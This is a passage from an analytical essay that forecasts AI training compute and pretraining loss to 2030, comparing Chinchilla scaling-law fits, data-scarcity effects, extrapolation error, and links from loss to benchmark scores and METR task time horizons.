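| Four years of better algorithms, measured by loss | 1.3 to 1.7 in effective compute | No | Larger runs, for part of the gain |
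| Four passes over the same text | 0.6 in tokens | Yes | Compute to train on the extra tokens |
| Images, video and audio | 0.3 to 0.5 in tokens, but about 0 for predicting text | Yes | The same |
| Rewritten text | 0.2 to 0.3 in tokens by loss, 0.5 or more by test scores | No | The same |

### Why the gains don't multiply

Multiplying the baseline of 2e29 FLOP by all the high estimates gives about 1.5e32 FLOP, or 760 times the baseline. These estimates are 7x for multi-site training, 10x for the compute that images, video and audio could support, 3.2x for rewritten text, 2x for 4-bit arithmetic and 1.7x for older chips.

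Almost all of that is a mistake, because the baseline already includes multi-site training and multimodal data. Rewritten text is not in the baseline, but it adds data rather than compute. That leaves 4-bit arithmetic and older chips, which together raise compute by at most 3.4x, to about 7e29 FLOP. The baseline also assumes that training runs become three times as long as Llama 3.1 405B's. If runs don't get longer, that cancels nearly all of the 3.4x gain.

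Multi-site training raises only the power limit, so a developer with 10 million H100-equivalents on one campus gains no compute by spreading them across ten campuses.

A developer who is short of text can train a larger model instead. So although Epoch AI treats data as another limit on the size of a run, it seems better to estimate compute from the limits on power, chips, latency and money, and then work out what loss the available data allow.

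Data beyond what the compute can use do not lower the predicted loss. With the replication's coefficients, the best split of 2e29 FLOP is about 50 trillion parameters and 670 trillion tokens. That is 13 tokens per parameter, because the best model size grows slightly faster than the amount of data as compute increases. If the developer had 20 quadrillion tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range, and trained on all of them, the model could have only 1.7 trillion parameters. Its predicted loss would be no lower than that of a run of 7e27 FLOP with the best split.

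Algorithmic gains also overlap with the data gains, because Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic progress includes improvements in training data. A forecaster who multiplies that measure by a gain from rewritten text counts some progress twice.

### The loss with enough data

The next table gives the predicted loss for compute-optimal runs, in nats per token. It starts from 5e26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run, and uses both sets of Chinchilla coefficients, with the original ones unrounded. Epoch AI's highest data estimate would support a run of 2e32 FLOP, but this is far more than the chip supply could allow by 2030, so it serves only as an outer bound.

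| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, replication | Total loss, replication | Reducible loss, original | Total loss, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5e26 | 0.047 | 1.864 | 0.079 | 1.772 |
| 2e29 | 0.016 | 1.833 | 0.031 | 1.725 |
| 2e30 | 0.011 | 1.828 | 0.022 | 1.715 |
| 2e32 | 0.005 | 1.822 | 0.011 | 1.704 |

Increasing compute 400-fold, from Grok 4's level to the baseline, lowers the total loss by 0.031 nats with the replication's coefficients and by 0.048 nats with the original ones. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 15.5% to 16.0% in the first case and from 17.0% to 17.8% in the second. With the rounded coefficients printed in DeepMind's paper, the reducible loss falls by 0.051 nats, from 0.085 to 0.034.

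Changes to the baseline affect the predicted loss even less. Ten times the baseline's compute lowers the loss by another 0.005 to 0.009 nats. The 3.4x gain from 4-bit arithmetic and older chips, if a developer got all of it, would lower it by 0.003 to 0.005 nats. Having only a third of the baseline's compute would raise it by about the same amount.

Four more years of algorithmic progress at 2.1x to 2.7x a year would lower the predicted loss by 0.007 to 0.014 nats, more than any physical gain that the baseline leaves out. The estimate rests on the convenient assumption that better methods act exactly like more compute, which has not been measured.

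### When scarce text starts to cost much

These losses assume that the developer has as many tokens as the best split requires. The next table compares them with the losses of runs limited to 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of text with repetition included. The last column gives the size of a balanced run that would reach the same loss as each limited run.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Coefficients | Reducible loss, enough text | Reducible loss, 300 trillion tokens | Equivalent balanced run (FLOP) |
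|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e29 | Replication | 0.016 | 0.017 | 1.6e29 |
| 2e30 | Replication | 0.011 | 0.013 | 5.8e29 |
| 2e31 | Replication | 0.007 | 0.012 | 1.2e30 |
| 2e29 | Original | 0.031 | 0.038 | 5.8e28 |
| 2e30 | Original | 0.022 | 0.034 | 1.1e29 |
| 2e31 | Original | 0.015 | 0.032 | 1.6e29 |

With the replication's coefficients, data scarcity hardly matters at the baseline, where it raises the loss by less than 0.001 nats, the same effect as losing a fifth of the compute. At 2e30 FLOP it is like losing about 70% of the compute, and at 2e31 FLOP about 94%. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens, however large, can't reach a lower loss than a balanced run of 2.2e30 FLOP.

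With the original coefficients, the data shortage begins at a tenth of the compute. Their data term shrinks more slowly, so the best split of 2e29 FLOP between model size and data requires about 2,400 trillion tokens. With only 300 trillion, even a run of 2e31 FLOP ends with a slightly higher loss than the baseline run would have with enough text. The predicted effect of the shortage therefore depends heavily on which fit is used. The replication fits DeepMind's runs better, so the milder shortage it predicts deserves more weight.

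The rows for 2e31 FLOP are probably too optimistic. A model that uses this much compute on 300 trillion tokens has 37 parameters per token, and little data supports the formula at that ratio. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit all had more than 2.5 parameters per token. These runs had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute, and nobody knows why. A model this large could also overfit, which the formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* accounts for.

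### How far the formula stretches

The two fits disagree at 5e26 FLOP by 0.092 nats. That is two to three times the whole improvement that either predicts between there and the baseline. Within the range of DeepMind's experiments they agree closely, and the gap opens only as they extrapolate:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss, replication | Total loss, original | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
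| 1e20 | 2.553 | 2.553 | Under 0.001 |
| 5e22 (about the largest original run) | 2.060 | 2.022 | 0.04 |
| 5e26 | 1.864 | 1.772 | 0.09 |
| 2e29 | 1.833 | 1.725 | 0.11 |

Most of the gap comes from the irreducible loss E. Its standard error in the replication is 0.03 nats, about the size of the projected gain. E is the same for both runs and cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the fall in loss is better known than its level. The fall is still not known well, because a fit with a lower E leaves more loss for scaling to remove.

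*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the predicted reducible loss is off by 5% after a tenfold extrapolation, but by 36% after the 4-million-fold extrapolation from DeepMind's largest run to the baseline.

Researchers can test a formula by hiding the runs in a dataset that used the most compute and predicting their loss from runs that used less. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, the Chinchilla formula's typical error in this test was 2.3% on DeepMind's data and 2.2% to 9.8% on four other published datasets. For comparison, the whole fall in loss from Grok 4's compute to the baseline is 1.7% to 2.7%. Videau and colleagues ran a similar test on 112 high-compute runs. Near the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the Chinchilla formula had an error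 of 3.5%, while a plain power law in compute, fitted only to runs with a single ratio, had an error of 0.8%.

So for a balanced run, the simplest curve may be the best. But it can't be used to answer the question about scarce text, which requires separate estimates of the parameter term and the data term. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows that these estimates become much less precise when all the runs share one ratio of tokens to parameters. With exponents close to the original Chinchilla values, the uncertainty about the parameter term's coefficient, A, is about 17 times as wide as the uncertainty about the two terms combined.

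Developers are in a better position than outsiders to predict the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens from experiments that used 300 times less compute. A developer whose own runs are near 5e26 FLOP would have to extrapolate not much further than this, 400-fold, to reach the baseline. Over a 400-fold extrapolation, an error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the reducible loss by 13%.

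Even a perfectly fitted formula would be less useful at this scale. Czech and colleagues point out that once the irreducible loss dominates, the formula rates every way of splitting the compute about equally. With the replication's coefficients, the reducible part is under 1% of the total loss at the baseline. The run that used all 20 quadrillion tokens would waste 96% of its compute, yet its loss would be only 0.013 nats higher. If such small differences in loss affect what a model can do, total loss is a poor measure of capability.

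### What this loss leaves out

The coefficients apply to the text DeepMind used in 2022. A run in 2030 would probably contain far more code, synthetic text and images, and different data can change the curve itself.

Changing the pretraining data, as several of the gains in the table do, can also break the link between loss and capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which pretraining loss matched capability across changes in scale, model design and tokeniser, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

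In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

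Reinforcement learning is a bigger omission. If a developer spent half the baseline's 2e29 FLOP on it, only 1e29 would remain for pretraining, and the formula would predict a loss 0.002 to 0.004 nats higher. The formula would not count any benefit from the other half, although the developer spent it to make the model more capable.

An experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) suggests how large a difference between models pretraining loss can miss. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words from the list and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four steps in one turn, while R1, its version that reasons before answering, managed over 100.

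Nobody outside the laboratories can yet fit a scaling law that covers both stages of training for frontier models. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of models answering without written reasoning, could not analyse the effect of reinforcement-learning compute because most developers don't disclose how much they use.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that average benchmark error falls steadily as loss falls:

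average error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the runs. The formula predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, based on experiments that used 20 times less compute.

Under the formula, a small fall in loss produces a small rise in scores. If γ is 1 and a model's error is 50 points below ε, a fall of 0.031 to 0.048 nats improves the average score by 1.6 to 2.4 points. Even a model with no reducible loss left would gain only 2.4 to 4.1 points over one trained with Grok 4's compute. These figures are only illustrative, since γ depends on the tasks and the data.

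Averages also hide differences between tasks. Gadre and colleagues used 17 tasks, chosen because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. Lourie and colleagues examined the full set of 46 and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved up and down, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the test. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways.

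The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest, because average performance over well-behaved tasks can be predictable even when performance on most individual tasks is not. Some irregularity also comes from testing too narrow a range of models. One task showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but showed one in a study with a wider range of losses.

Later evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) bypasses loss and finds that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in training compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) collects counterexamples to the link between loss and performance. Models with the same loss can have quite different scores, and translation quality can decline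 while the loss keeps improving.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) may explain some of the noise. It looks at the best scores developers have reached after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining compute. Those scores rise steadily with compute, but models that have only been pretrained often do worse than smaller ones from other families. Pretraining compute seems to set how capable a model can become, and the later stages determine how much of that capability the developer gets.

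### A small fall or a large gain

Epoch AI expects a run of 2e29 FLOP to be as drastic an advance over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, because each step is a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The replication's formula gives this mixed support. For balanced runs of these sizes, it predicts that both steps cut the reducible loss by 81%, but that the earlier step lowers the loss by 0.35 nats and the later one by only 0.07.

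A pessimist would focus on the 0.07. On this view, models have already learned most of what they can about predicting text, and each further tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last for a smaller improvement.

On the optimistic reading, the remaining errors are what limit a model on long tasks, so the proportional cut counts. Sinha and colleagues give a simple formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it completes half the time has:

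steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can complete at that success rate, although its accuracy on single steps rises by only half a percentage point.

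The result depends mainly on how a lower loss changes p, which the scaling law can't determine. The baseline run would extend those 69 steps to 70 or 71 if errors per step fell in proportion to the total loss, but to between 175 and 200 if they fell in proportion to the reducible loss.

The running-total experiment supports the optimistic reading, at least on easy steps. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, with no sign of diminishing returns. Each family had at most four sizes, too few for a scaling law. Contrary to the simple formula, models made more mistakes once they had seen their own earlier ones. This was also true of larger models, but not of models that reason before answering.

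METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length more realistically. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares this horizon with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where the training methods stay the same. On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but it levelled off for the largest models.

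Some of the levelling off came from the Llama models having different ratios of tokens to parameters. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to work out each model's loss, then replaced the model's compute with the least compute that could reach that loss. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation instead of 91%. This result is some of the best evidence that the reducible loss, small as it is, tracks something useful. But it comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues estimated many of the horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them.

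Their figures imply that the horizon grows with roughly the square root of training compute when methods stay the same. The 400-fold increase to the baseline would then lengthen the horizon about 20-fold. *Think Fast* suggests a similar gain of about 18-fold. Among the best models for their size, doubling the horizon without written reasoning took 2.1 times as many active parameters, and the balanced baseline model has 22 times as many as one trained with Grok 4's compute. But only four models define that trend. For mixture-of-experts models alone, a doubling took 13 times as many parameters, which would reduce the gain to little more than twofold.

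Whitfill and colleagues go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which need compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they estimate that models will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

That forecast assumes the horizon will keep doubling every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Yet the largest known training run has stayed at 5e26 FLOP since July 2025. Abilities have recently grown much faster than pretraining compute can explain, so forecasting them directly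 from the predicted loss would probably underestimate what models can do in 2030.
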